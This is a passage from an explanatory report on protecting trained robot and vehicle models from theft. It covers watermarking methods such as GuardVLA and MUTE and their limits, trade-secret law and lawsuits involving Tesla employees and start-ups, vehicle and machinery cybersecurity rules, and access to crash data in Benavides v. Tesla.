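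Strong smoothing or added jitter worked better for a thief. In the single-arm π0.5 test, both kept the robot's task success near 95 percent and left detection below 20 percent, even after 64 runs. A controller that smooths commands for ordinary reasons could have the same effect.

The method's main weakness is that the mark comes from the software that supplies the seeds, not from the weights. Liu and colleagues designed it to catch a customer who resells a sealed package without opening it. If a thief reads the weights out of a robot's memory and runs them with an ordinary random number generator, there is no mark. The mark also disappears if the thief trains an imitation. The test did no better than chance on student models trained on the marked models' movements. A more repetitive mark partly survived this training, but it was easier to discover and allowed far fewer different keys.

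### A mark in the training pictures

GuardVLA, proposed by Sun and colleagues, puts the mark into the model's weights. A separate network hides a short secret message in every training picture as a faint pattern, and the owner fine-tunes the robot model on these pictures in the usual way. For the model π0.5, the method slightly warps the pictures instead. The finished model works normally with ordinary camera images, but its internal calculations differ slightly from those of a model trained without the pattern.

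To detect this difference, the owner also trains an unmarked model and a model on pictures that contain random other messages. The owner then uses these two models and the marked one to train two test parts. One replaces the projector, which passes information from the model's vision part to its language part. The other replaces the part that outputs movements, and instead gives a probability that the model is marked. During a test, the owner first checks that the suspect model can still do its tasks, then swaps in both parts and averages the probabilities over many trials.

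Sun and colleagues tested GuardVLA on three models, OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter and π0.5, with a simulated Franka arm. Marked models scored between 99.72 and 100 percent, and unmarked models scored at most 0.6 percent. Marked models' success rates ranged from 2.8 percentage points lower to 3.6 points higher than those of unmarked models, depending on the model and tasks. Marked models still scored close to 100 percent after fine-tuning on different tasks, or with one camera instead of two.

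The mark also survived three attempts to remove it from OpenVLA-OFT, which normally succeeded in 96.8 percent of trials. Storing the weights in 4 bits cut the success rate to 86.4 percent, and retraining the model specifically to evade the test for the mark cut it to 86.6 percent. In the third attempt, a student model trained to imitate the marked one succeeded in 93.2 percent of trials. All three versions still scored about 100 percent on the test. But the student started from the marked model's weights and trained for only 400 steps, so the experiment does not show whether the mark would survive in an imitation that started from different weights.

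GuardVLA avoids the danger of the drawing on the stop sign, because the robot's normal parts have no trained reaction to a secret picture. The robot also doesn't need to move strangely during a test, since the test's output is a probability. Sun and colleagues also tried a version in which the test parts make a marked robot follow a distinctive path. This lets an observer see the result, but nobody should stand near the robot during the test.

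The test requires the owner to swap parts inside the suspect model, which a thief is unlikely to allow without a court order. Preparation also takes a lot of computation. Each of the three training runs took about 228 hours of graphics processor time, although an owner who was going to fine-tune the model anyway needs only two extra runs.

Such a test could wrongly identify an innocent company's model as a copy. When Sun and colleagues used only the part that outputs the probability and kept the original projector, an official unmarked model scored 98 percent. When they also used the new projector, the score for unmarked models fell to 0.01 percent. That solved the problem for the models they tried, but an innocent competitor's model would not be among them. Their rule for setting the threshold relies on many queries to just two unmarked models. More queries would measure those two more precisely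 but would not show how a third would score.

### Demonstrations that resist training

A company may also want to protect the recordings that robot models learn from. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* presents MUTE, a method for owners who want to publish demonstrations for testing existing models but don't want others to train on them. Like GuardVLA, MUTE adds faint patterns to the pictures, but its patterns are meant to spoil training. Researchers can still compare a trained model's predicted movements with the recorded ones.

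Each pattern encodes the movement that follows in the recording. A new model trained on these recordings learns to predict the movement from the pattern instead of from the cup or plate in the picture, so it fails on real camera images, which have no pattern. One such model had a prediction error of 0.013 on protected pictures and 0.742 on clean ones. The patterns change no pixel by more than 4 of 255 brightness levels. MUTE also selects patterns that already trained models respond to weakly and places them where those models are least sensitive.

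On three sets of simulated tasks, the small robot model SmolVLA succeeded in at most 7 percent of trials after training on protected demonstrations, compared with 74 to 85 percent after training on clean ones. The measured error of a finished model changed by no more than 2 percent. On a real two-armed robot, π0 trained on clean demonstrations handed over a cup in 90 percent of trials and washed a dish in 60 percent. After training on protected demonstrations, it failed every time.

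The protection was weaker on Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks, where SmolVLA still succeeded 33.4 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent after clean training. The 7 percent success rate was an average over ten tasks. Eight had no successes, but one remained learnable, with a success rate of 62 percent.

Simple image processing removes some of the protection. Converting the images to greyscale before training raised SmolVLA's success rate from 7 to 23.4 percent, and reducing the number of colours raised it to 30.4 percent. A modified version of MUTE held the success rate to zero on greyscale images, but there is no result for it with fewer colours. The tests also assume that the person training the model has no clean demonstrations of their own to add.

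MUTE leaves no mark that would identify a copied model, and it doesn't protect a model that the owner has already trained. It can also be dangerous, because a developer who doesn't know that the recordings are protected could train a model that looks accurate on them but makes a robot move unpredictably. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* therefore recommends that owners label protected recordings and developers test their models on clean ones.

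### When the result is disputed

A thief can add a second watermark to a stolen model and claim to own it. NXP points out that this doesn't remove the first watermark, but a test will then support both claims. The order in which the marks were added can settle the dispute, because the true owner should have an earlier version without the thief's mark, while every version the thief has contains the owner's. NXP's tool also sends an email as a time-stamped record of the watermarking.

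A date also matters because a false claimant can search for a key that happens to fit. Liu and colleagues set a threshold that gives one false match in 1,000 keys, so someone trying random keys would need about 1,000 attempts on average. If 1,000 honest companies had keys, on average one of them would match somebody else's model. Liu and colleagues estimate that raising the threshold from 11.8 to 18.3 would cut false matches to one in a million and still recognise the right key. This estimate comes from a curve fitted to their results, and they warn against relying too heavily on the method in legal disputes. An owner who deposits the key with a notary before any dispute can at least show that they did not search for it afterwards.

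GuardVLA has a similar limit. Its tests used a six-bit message, which has only 64 possible values, so a system with many owners would need longer messages or another way to tell the owners apart.

A match also doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules. If a company publishes a marked model, every licensed adaptation may carry the mark. Two competitors who started from that model would each appear to have copied the other. With GuardVLA, the training pictures might also pass on the mark. If they leaked, a company that bought them in good faith and trained its own model on them could fail the test without ever having the owner's weights.

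A poor test can wrongly flag a rival's model as a copy if it was trained on the same public data, even without the hidden pattern. The official model that scored 98 percent in the weaker GuardVLA test had been trained on the same public collection of robot tasks as the marked model. When an owner checks a test on unrelated models, some of them should therefore have been trained on the same data as the marked model.

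## Departing employees, trade secrets and contracts

Encryption and binding protect the copy of a model that leaves the company, but they don't stop an employee with access to the training servers from taking the weights, because training software has to read and change them. Tesla encrypts its weights before a car downloads them, so an engineer on the training team could copy them before they are encrypted. At a company like Waymo, an engineer could also take the large teacher models, which can't be extracted from a car.

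A model's weights, its training code, the labelled data and an engineer's knowledge are all valuable to a rival. The weights run immediately on suitable hardware but become outdated. With the training code, a rival can make its own models if it also has the data. Labelled data takes up far more space than code, but a rival can use it to train any type of network, now or in five years. An engineer who remembers which camera positions failed can save a new employer months without taking any files or equipment.

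### What the owner has to prove

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main US federal law on trade secrets, the owner must first show that its information is a trade secret. The information must be valuable because it is secret, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it, and others must not be able to discover it readily by proper means. The owner must then prove misappropriation, meaning that the defendant acquired the secret improperly, for example by theft or by breaking a promise of confidentiality, or used or disclosed it without permission.

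The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has nearly the same definition. It also covers goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, if the seller or importer knew or should have known about the theft. A German machine builder could therefore sue the importer of a machine that contains a stolen inspection model, even if someone else copied the model.

A model's weights fit the definition of a trade secret well, since nobody can guess them. The owner is more likely to have trouble showing that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. Steptoe, an American law firm, warns that a company may lose trade-secret protection altogether if it has a strict policy but does not enforce it. A builder that ships its model as a readable file could face a similar objection. Encrypting the file may therefore help in court, even if a skilled attacker can get past the encryption.

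Proving that a rival used a trade secret is harder than proving that it copied one. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls proof of use one of the hardest questions in AI trade secret cases. If a rival trained its model on stolen road images, the model's weights would not contain the images in a form that a lawyer could identify.

Knowledge in an engineer's memory is even harder to control. The EU directive leaves employees free to use experience and skills they acquired honestly in their normal work, and an American court may not keep someone out of a job merely because of what they know. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed a suit by Elon Musk's xAI accusing OpenAI of encouraging recruits to steal code. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new employee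 about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

A court may refuse an urgent order even when a company alleges that a former employee took files. In 2022 Tesla accused a former engineer, Alexander Yatskov, of taking confidential files about Dojo, its computer for training AI, and handing back a dummy laptop. Judge Donato refused to grant a restraining order, saying, "I'm not invading a man's privacy, just because you're worried," according to Attorney at Law Magazine's *Trade Secrets and the Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2022). Yatskov settled in 2023 and agreed to pay Tesla an undisclosed sum, according to Reuters' *Tesla settles with engineer accused of taking AI trade secrets* (2023).

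### Copyright and patents

Copyright protects original expression by a human author. It covers the training code, but software sets the weights automatically, so it is uncertain whether they qualify. Even if they did, a rival who trained an imitation on the model's outputs would not have copied any weights. The EU also gives companies that invest substantially in a database a right lasting 15 years. This right could cover a collection of labelled road images, but it fits weights poorly because it requires a collection of independent items, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

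A patent can protect a new training method, or a new way to control a machine with a model, for up to 20 years, even against a competitor who had the same idea independently. But the owner has to publish the invention, and a model's learned numbers can't be patented because a list of numbers is not an invention. It is also hard for the owner to detect a competitor using the patented method on its own servers. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers see the weak protection from other rights as one reason AI companies sue over trade secrets.

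### Taking apart a machine you own

Trade-secret law generally lets people study a product they have bought. Under the American act, reverse engineering is not an improper means of finding out a secret. The EU directive permits people to observe, take apart and test a product that is on the market or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid duty not to. If a competitor bought a vial-inspection machine and found a readable model on its drive, the builder might have no trade-secret claim.

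The builder can try to close this gap with a contract that forbids the buyer from extracting the weights or training another model on the machine's outputs. American courts have often enforced bans on reverse engineering. In the EU, a licence cannot take away a lawful user's right to observe and test how a computer program works, though it is unclear how far the rules for programs apply to weights. A contract also binds only those who agree to it, so it usually does not bind someone who buys the machine from a scrapyard.

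Rules against breaking technical locks apply even to people who have signed no contract. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, with exceptions, including some for repair and security research. The EU has similar rules. If copyright does not cover model weights, the American ban might not apply to a lock that protects only weights. But the same lock usually also protects ordinary software, which copyright does cover, so a competitor who defeated a car's secure boot to reach the model would still take a serious legal risk.

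The law is less clear about copying a model through queries. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an American appeals court held that using an automated program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. But those queries went to another company's server, while recording the movements of a robot you own looks more like testing a product, unless the contract forbids it.

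### Tesla and Guangzhi Cao

Guangzhi Cao worked on the neural network behind Tesla's Autopilot from April 2017 until January 2019. He then joined XMotors, the American subsidiary of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. In its complaint that March, Tesla (2019) alleged that he had copied more than 300,000 files and directories to his personal iCloud account and deleted over 120,000 files from his work computer before leaving.

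Tesla claimed three collections of source code as trade secrets. The first is firmware that runs basic functions of the car. The second is the Autopilot code, which makes driving decisions using what the network recognises in the camera images. The third trains the network and does not run in the cars, so no protection in the car could have kept it secret. Tesla did not list weights among the secrets.

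Cao admitted in court papers that he had uploaded the code but denied stealing trade secrets, according to Engadget's *Former Tesla employee admits to storing Autopilot source code* (2019). According to Steptoe, he also admitted copying Tesla material to a thumb drive. He said that managers routinely let employees keep sensitive work on personal devices, and that he had deleted the files, smashed the drive with a hammer and flushed it down a toilet. Tesla called the story about the drive "unbelievable".

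Tesla never sued XMotors, but the court ordered XMotors to submit its driving code to a neutral reviewer. InsideEVs' *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP* reports that the reviewer found no Tesla technology in it. The court made no such finding, and XMotors itself said only that Tesla had found no substantive or credible evidence against it. Tesla and Cao settled in April 2021, before trial. Ren reports in the South China Morning Post that Cao agreed to a token payment, apologised and admitted copying Tesla's code to his account. The case therefore establishes that an employee copied the code, but not that a competitor used it.

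### Tesla and Proception

Zhongjie "Jay" Li worked on touch sensors for the hands of Tesla's Optimus robot until the company moved him to the team for the robot's chest computer on 1 July 2024. He left on 13 September. Six days later he and a co-founder incorporated Proception, which makes robot hands. The start-up announced its first hands in March 2025. Tesla (2025) sued that June, alleging that Li had downloaded files to two personal phones and that Proception could not have worked so fast without them. In its case against the start-up Bot Auto, CreateAI also relied on how fast Bot Auto had worked.

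The files Tesla described include sensor diagrams, records of grip tests, a supplier list, a 353-slide presentation on touch sensing, and source code for the hand and its actuators, the parts that move it. The list of secrets also includes "models", but the files described under that name appear to be engineering models of the hand and forearm. Tesla did not itemise any network weights among the files downloaded or otherwise accessed. It told the court that it held about 226 patents across AI and robotics, but it based this case on secrecy and contracts.

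In November 2025 the court refused to stop Proception from shipping its products. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Denied Injunction in Robotics Startup Trade Secrets Suit* (2025), the court found that Tesla had adequately identified its secrets and would probably suffer irreparable harm without an order, but had not shown it was likely to prove misappropriation. The ruling was preliminary, based on the evidence so far.

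The two sides settled in June 2026 and Tesla dropped the case. The Next Web's *A former Tesla Optimus engineer settled a trade secret lawsuit* (2026) reports that Proception had by then raised $11 million and begun shipping robotic hands to researchers and robotics companies.

### JoyIn and OpenAI

On 10 September 2026 JoyIn, a robotics start-up in Suzhou, announced Aether, a model for controlling humanoid robots. The same day its chief executive, Guo Renjie, published an open letter accusing OpenAI of "a direct distillation of us without any modifications". *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else* (Wright, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI distilled JoyIn's AI systems.

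But JoyIn's published complaints, as listed in *JoyIn accuses OpenAI of copying its ideas and website* (Constantin, 2026), are about technical architecture and ideas, the concept of an alien intelligence, and the design of a website, not copied weights. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model whose web page Guo objected to, a week before JoyIn announced Aether. It is hard to see how an outsider could have queried Aether before then, and similar ideas would not show that anyone had.

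JoyIn's public disclosures are its best evidence that OpenAI could have seen its ideas, but they would also hurt a trade-secret claim. According to 凤凰网's *一家中国初创企业三问OpenAI，官网、概念、理念怎么都撞了？* (2026), published on the Chinese news site Phoenix, JoyIn counted more than ten similarities. It had put its visual design and its ideas about alien minds on its public website in July and presented its framework in Silicon Valley in August. Published ideas are no longer secret, though copyright might still protect the look of the page. Constantin could not verify the claims, and OpenAI did not immediately answer CNBC's request for comment. JoyIn says it has started a lawsuit.

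### Are insiders the greater threat?

None of the lawsuits involving Cao, Li or JoyIn was about copied weights, so they give only limited support to the common claim that a company's own staff threaten its models more than hardware attackers do. They do show that former employees had large amounts of code and design data in private accounts or on personal devices, or that their employers believed they did.

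Lawsuits also record only the cases that a company detects and decides to pursue. An employee has a name, an account and a new job that people can look up, while someone who reads a model out of a car in a garage usually leaves no record on the company's servers. If ten insiders and ten hardware attackers each copied a model, and companies detected 30 percent of the insiders but only 1 percent of the hardware attackers, they would catch three insiders on average and, about 90 percent of the time, no hardware attackers.

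What each person can reach is better evidence than the number of lawsuits.

| | Engineer with full access to the training servers | Someone who holds a car or robot |
|---|---|---|
| Models within reach | Large teachers, finished students and unreleased versions | The student in that machine |
| Training code and labelled data | Yes | Normally no |
| Main obstacle | Company controls, and the risk of being identified | Whatever encryption and secure boot the maker added |
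| Number of people | Perhaps dozens | Up to hundreds of thousands, few with the skills |

Insiders are probably a greater threat than outsiders to a carmaker that encrypts its weights well, since they can take more with less effort. This is much less certain for a small machine builder that leaves a readable model on every machine, because the customer's staff can copy it too.

### Limits and logs

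Tesla told the court that in 2019 about 800 of its 45,000 employees could open the firmware code, about 200 could open some part of the Autopilot code, and about 40 could open the code for training the network. The Autopilot team worked behind a turnstile, and company policy banned private cloud storage. These limits did not stop Cao, because he was entitled to see all three collections of code. By Tesla's account, he began backing up entire collections in March 2018, and the company discovered the backups in February 2019, seven weeks after he left.

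In Li's case, Tesla could list by date the files he had opened, including his last access at 8:55 pm on his final day. These logs helped Tesla sue. But if Tesla's account is right, Li could still open the hand files more than ten weeks after he changed teams, and could do so through a phone browser that company policy prohibited.

Steptoe suggests blocking connections to personal devices and cloud accounts, or monitoring them and checking them before an employee leaves. It also suggests setting systems to detect unusual use. The weights of a 3.5-gigabyte model take less than five minutes to copy over a connection of 100 megabits a second, so an alarm that somebody reads the next morning comes too late to stop the copying. A company can let engineers start training runs and see the results without letting them download the weights, and require a second person to approve each export. Some engineers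 will still need the weights to find faults, but the company can keep that group small and review its membership whenever someone changes teams.

The new employer also has reasons to be careful. XMotors put Cao on leave on the day Tesla sued and had his devices copied for forensic examination, which Steptoe considers prudent. Job interviews can also lead to lawsuits. In a July 2026 lawsuit, Apple alleges that OpenAI's head of hardware told applicants from Apple to share company secrets (Gil, 2026, *Apple Is Coming for the People Building OpenAI’s Future*). That dispute is about manufacturing and unreleased products, not trained models.

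### Contracts between builder and factory

A contract for an inspection model should name the weights and say who may hold them, on which machines, and for what purpose. The factory and the builder may each think they own the model, the factory because its products are in the training pictures and the builder because its engineers did the training. Supplying data does not in itself make the factory the owner of the weights. A clause transferring "all copyright in the model" is not enough either, because there may be no copyright to transfer.

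One workable arrangement is for the builder to own the general model and the factory to own the adapter trained on the factory's data. The builder can then keep improving the general model for other customers. In the earlier welding example, the factory would also want to stop the builder from offering the adapter to a competitor, because the adapter contains the habits of the factory's own operators. The raw data needs a separate clause. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a company that holds non-personal data from a customer's connected machine may use it only under a contract with that customer. The customer may not use data obtained under the Act to develop a competing machine.

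Limits on copying must allow for maintenance. The factory needs a backup in case a computer fails, and its technicians may need to record the model's answers to find out why it rejects good vials. The contract can allow both while forbidding the factory to run the backup on a second line or train a replacement model on the recordings. It should extend the same duties to repair firms and other contractors who handle the machine.

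When the relationship ends, each side may have to return or delete what it holds. The contract should also cover backups, since returning a file achieves little if copies remain there. The builder can delete a factory's pictures, but a model trained on them still contains what it learned. If the builder mixed pictures from ten factories into one model, the only reliable way to remove one factory's contribution is to retrain the model without its pictures. If the builder instead trained a separate adapter for each factory, it can delete that factory's adapter. The factory also needs a right to keep using the model already in its machine, or it may have to stop the line on the day the contract expires.

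If one side breaks these terms, the other can sue for breach of contract without proving that the model was a trade secret. It usually cannot sue a stranger who later buys the machine at auction, so the contract should require the factory either to erase the model before selling the machine or to make the buyer accept the same terms.

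## Security rules, and who may look inside

Contracts let companies decide how well to protect a model. Security law makes some protections mandatory, mainly to stop intruders from interfering with machines and hurting people. Some of the rules also help prevent theft, although most of them never mention trained models.

### Rules for vehicles

UN Regulation No. 155 sets cybersecurity requirements that a carmaker must meet before it can sell a type of vehicle. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. Japan and South Korea have similar rules, but the United States has not adopted it. An annex to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) lists threats that the carmaker must consider, including the extraction of "copyright or proprietary software from vehicle systems (product piracy)" (entry 19.1). The matching countermeasure, M7, is access control to protect the vehicle's data and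 code.

M7 covers data as well as software, so a carmaker can't avoid it by arguing that weights are numbers. The carmaker must assess the risks and choose proportionate measures, but M7 doesn't require encryption or binding. An approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle.

Other entries cover routes to a model that have come up in earlier sections. Carmakers must store cryptographic keys securely, for example in a security module, and limit what their own staff can do on the servers. They must also deal with leftovers from development, such as debug ports and developer passwords. The test loader that the Berlin team switched back on in Nvidia's chip was one such leftover.

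According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the British government's Vehicle Certification Agency, the requirements of UN Regulation No. 155 closely match those of ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard. *Automotive Cybersecurity Regulatory Framework* (Flix, Lujan Tutusaus and Hidalgo, 2026) describes the standard as a common language for managing cybersecurity risks. The standard is voluntary and doesn't name trained models. A company following it lists what needs protecting and rates the harm that an attack could do to road users' safety, finances, privacy or use of the vehicle. The theft of a driving model may not harm road users, and the company can choose whether to add its own losses as a further category. The regulation defines risk more broadly, as possible harm to an organisation or an individual.

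China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its scope, as set out in SAC's *GB 44495-2024 Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (2024), covers cars, goods vehicles and trailers with electronic controls, and does not mention trained models. Two companion standards, on software updates and on storing automated-driving data, took effect the same day, according to SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity*. TechNode reports that a safety standard for cars that drive themselves under some or most conditions will follow on 1 July 2027. In November 2026, China published six drafts of technical guidance on AI in vehicles, according to Newly Possible's wiki page *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

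### Rules for factories and robots

IEC 62443 is a series of voluntary standards for industrial control systems, which a factory can make binding by writing them into a purchase contract. The standards cover the confidentiality of stored information, though they were not written with trained models in mind. A builder picks one of four security levels according to the attacker it expects, from somebody who causes damage by accident to a well-funded group of specialists. A determined competitor could therefore steal the model from a vial-inspection machine that meets the standard at a low security level.

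The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to a device or network, including most modern robots and production machines. It excludes cars, which have their own rules. The Act defines software as computer code, so a model's weights fit better under "data", which it also protects. *Cyber Resilience Act Annex 1* requires manufacturers to keep stored data confidential, for example by encrypting it, and to protect programs and data against changes "not authorised by the user". The user here is the factory, so this clause protects the factory against intruders but doesn't help the product's manufacturer stop the factory from altering the model. *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (Danish Standards, 2025) explains that how much protection a product needs depends on its risks.

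These product requirements apply only from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The Act counts an attack only if the system's owner did not permit it. A competitor who buys a machine and extracts its model owns that machine, so the manufacturer may not have to report it.

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive and starts to apply on 20 January 2027. Because it is a safety law, it covers tampering but not theft. Builders must protect software and data that the machine's safety depends on, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software. The regulation mentions machine learning only for safety functions whose behaviour can keep changing. A model that stops a robot arm when somebody comes too close could be one of these, but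 the vial-inspection model would not.

CISA and its partner agencies mention AI models in their guidance for operational technology. They warn that someone could manipulate a model to make it give wrong results or bypass safety measures, and they advise using access control, auditing and encryption, as for any other system. They also note that a factory may have to produce a record of its AI's decisions, which can be difficult. The guidance is only advice and is not mainly about model theft.

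| Rule | How it treats trained models | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | As software or data | In force in the EU for all new cars |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Not named, but a company can list them | Voluntary |
| GB 44495-2024 (China) | Not named in its scope | In force since January 2026 |
| IEC 62443 | As stored information | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |
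| Cyber Resilience Act | As data | Reporting duties in force, the rest from December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | As software or data that safety depends on; names machine learning for some safety functions | Applies from January 2027 |
| CISA guidance | Named, mainly as targets for manipulation | Advice |

### The same lock keeps other people out

The protections that keep thieves out of a machine also keep out mechanics. Secure boot blocks a repair shop's own diagnostic program, and if one key encrypts the whole drive, the camera recordings are hidden along with the model's weights.

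The Berlin researchers who broke into Tesla's Autopilot wrote in their talk summary, published by Chaos Computer Club, that the security that protects Tesla's code and models from competitors also keeps outsiders from seeing camera and sensor recordings that could help explain crashes.

Most people shut out of a protected model have no use for a file of its weights. The owner of a broken machine wants the same model to run on a new part. A repairer wants error messages and a way to register a replacement camera. A safety researcher may want to run the model on thousands of test images, and a crash investigator wants to know what the car detected and did.

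### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A court case over a crash in Florida tested this point. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. The car hit a parked vehicle and then a young couple. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

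Within about three minutes, the car had packed its video and other data into a file called a snapshot and sent it to Tesla. Once Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion.

Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla and asked for the data. Tesla replied that it had no snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla explained that staff had searched by the car's Autopilot computer number and by the trip number, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

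The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. An investigator had taken them to a Tesla service centre in June 2019, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the technician later swore he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence against it. Switching the computer on starts automatic processes, such as software updates, that could have destroyed the recording.

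The families' lawyers obtained the computers in August 2024. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but a hacker advising the lawyers objected. After long negotiations, the two sides agreed on terms for accessing the data, and they inspected the computers together on 30 October. The hacker found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it five and a half years earlier.

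Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) describes this history as a deliberate cover-up, and the families' lawyers agree. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence for that, but in April 2025 she held that Tesla had been negligent and ordered it to pay the costs of recovering the data. She refused to treat the car as defective without a trial on that question.

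In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It awarded $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that the jury should not have heard the evidence about the data. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026. In July, three state attorneys general asked the appeals court to overturn or reduce the award, as 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports.

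### Did the families need the weights?

The most important exhibit was a video made from the snapshot, with the model's detections drawn on the camera images. It showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet (52 metres) and a pedestrian from about 116 feet (35 metres), while planning a path straight through the place where the couple stood. At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so it was 1.9 seconds from the vehicle and 1.3 seconds from the pedestrian when it detected each. A driver needs about 2.5 seconds to react, so a warning based on either detection would probably have come too late. The families also said the radar had picked up the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet away, which would have left about 3.8 seconds.

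Tesla used the same video to argue that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. Both sides could argue from what the model had detected and planned, without knowing its weights.

The families' main arguments about the design did not depend on the weights either. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), they said that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and made sure that drivers paid attention. Electrek reports that the car's map data marked the area as restricted for automatic steering and that the logs showed no warning to take over, so neither fact had to be proved from the weights.

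Other crashes could raise harder questions. If the families had claimed that the model would have recognised the parked vehicle sooner in daylight, an expert could have tested this by brightening the recorded pictures and running the model on them. That test requires a working copy of the model but not readable weights. Showing that better training would have prevented the crash requires the training data and the maker's test results, which are not in the car.

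Some questions about a crash don't involve the model. After another fatal crash, in Texas, American investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Investigators can establish this from a record of the pedal's position, which the model's weights don't contain.

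So the families had to get past the protection around the data, though they did not need the weights. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not recover the data from a similar crash today.

### Who has a right to look

The EU's Data Act gives anyone who owns or leases a connected product a right to the data it generates. They can also have the data sent to somebody else, such as a repair shop. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must make this data directly accessible by default where relevant and technically feasible.

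Data that contains trade secrets is not exempt. The company has to say which parts are secret and can demand safeguards, such as a confidentiality agreement, before handing them over. It can withhold the data if the user does not agree to the safeguards or breaks them. It can also refuse in exceptional cases if it shows that it would very probably suffer serious economic damage despite the safeguards, but it must then notify the authorities.

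The right covers raw data and data that the product has only cleaned up or converted. It does not cover the weights, because using the car doesn't generate them. It may not cover a model's conclusions either, since the Act leaves out information that a company derives with its own complex algorithms. If so, a car owner could get the camera pictures but not the boxes that the model drew around pedestrians, which were the most useful part of the evidence in Florida. Benavides Leon's family would have had trouble using the right at all, because the car was McGee's.

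A new EU Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured people to get evidence from manufacturers. It covers software and AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the maker to disclose evidence, and the court can protect any trade secrets in it. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. Under a similar rule, a court might have presumed a defect when Tesla failed to find the snapshot, and Tesla could have had to pay far more than legal fees.

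Independent garages in the EU also have a right to diagnostic data. A security gateway in Fiat Chrysler cars required garages to register and connect to the carmaker's server before they could use all the diagnostic functions. In a 2023 case about the gateway, the EU's Court of Justice held that a carmaker could not add conditions that the law did not contain, even for security reasons. UN Regulation No. 155 doesn't override such rights, as it expressly leaves access to vehicles and their data to other laws.

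In the United States, permission to look inside comes mostly from exemptions to the ban on bypassing digital locks, which the Librarian of Congress decides every three years. The current exemptions, from October 2024, let owners bypass locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify a vehicle, or have someone else do it. A new exemption covers access to a vehicle's operational data. There is also an exemption for good-faith researchers looking for security flaws in devices they have lawfully acquired.

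The exemptions have large gaps. They permit bypassing a lock but not selling a tool to do it, so each garage would have to make its own. They do not override a contract that forbids reverse engineering or require a carmaker to hand over a key. Officials rejected a general repair exemption for industrial equipment and granted one only for machines that prepare food in shops and restaurants. The buyer of an American inspection machine may therefore need the builder's permission to unlock it, even to replace a broken part.

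Public investigators can demand much more. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes in the United States, can inspect a vehicle and order a company to provide records. The law limits how the board may publish trade secrets. The US road safety regulator can require answers about a suspected defect. In the EU, authorities that check vehicles already on sale can ask for access to software and algorithms. The Machinery Regulation will require a builder to show an authority the source code or programming logic of safety software if the authority needs it to check that the machine complies.

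These powers belong to officials, who investigate only some crashes. The Machinery Regulation will require certain machines to keep records of safety decisions for a year, but only so that a national authority can request them. An injured worker would have to go through a court to get them. UN Regulation No. 155 requires vehicles to support forensic analysis of cyber-attacks, but not of ordinary crashes.

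### Arrangements that could serve both sides

A carmaker could use separate keys for the recordings and the weights. Tesla already encrypts its weights with their own key. The car would encrypt its crash recordings with a second key and store two encrypted copies of that key, one that the maker can open and one that an independent body can. After a crash, the independent body would release the recordings to whoever has a right to them, and the weights would stay encrypted. The car should also sign each recording so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and keep its own copy until somebody confirms that another copy is safe.

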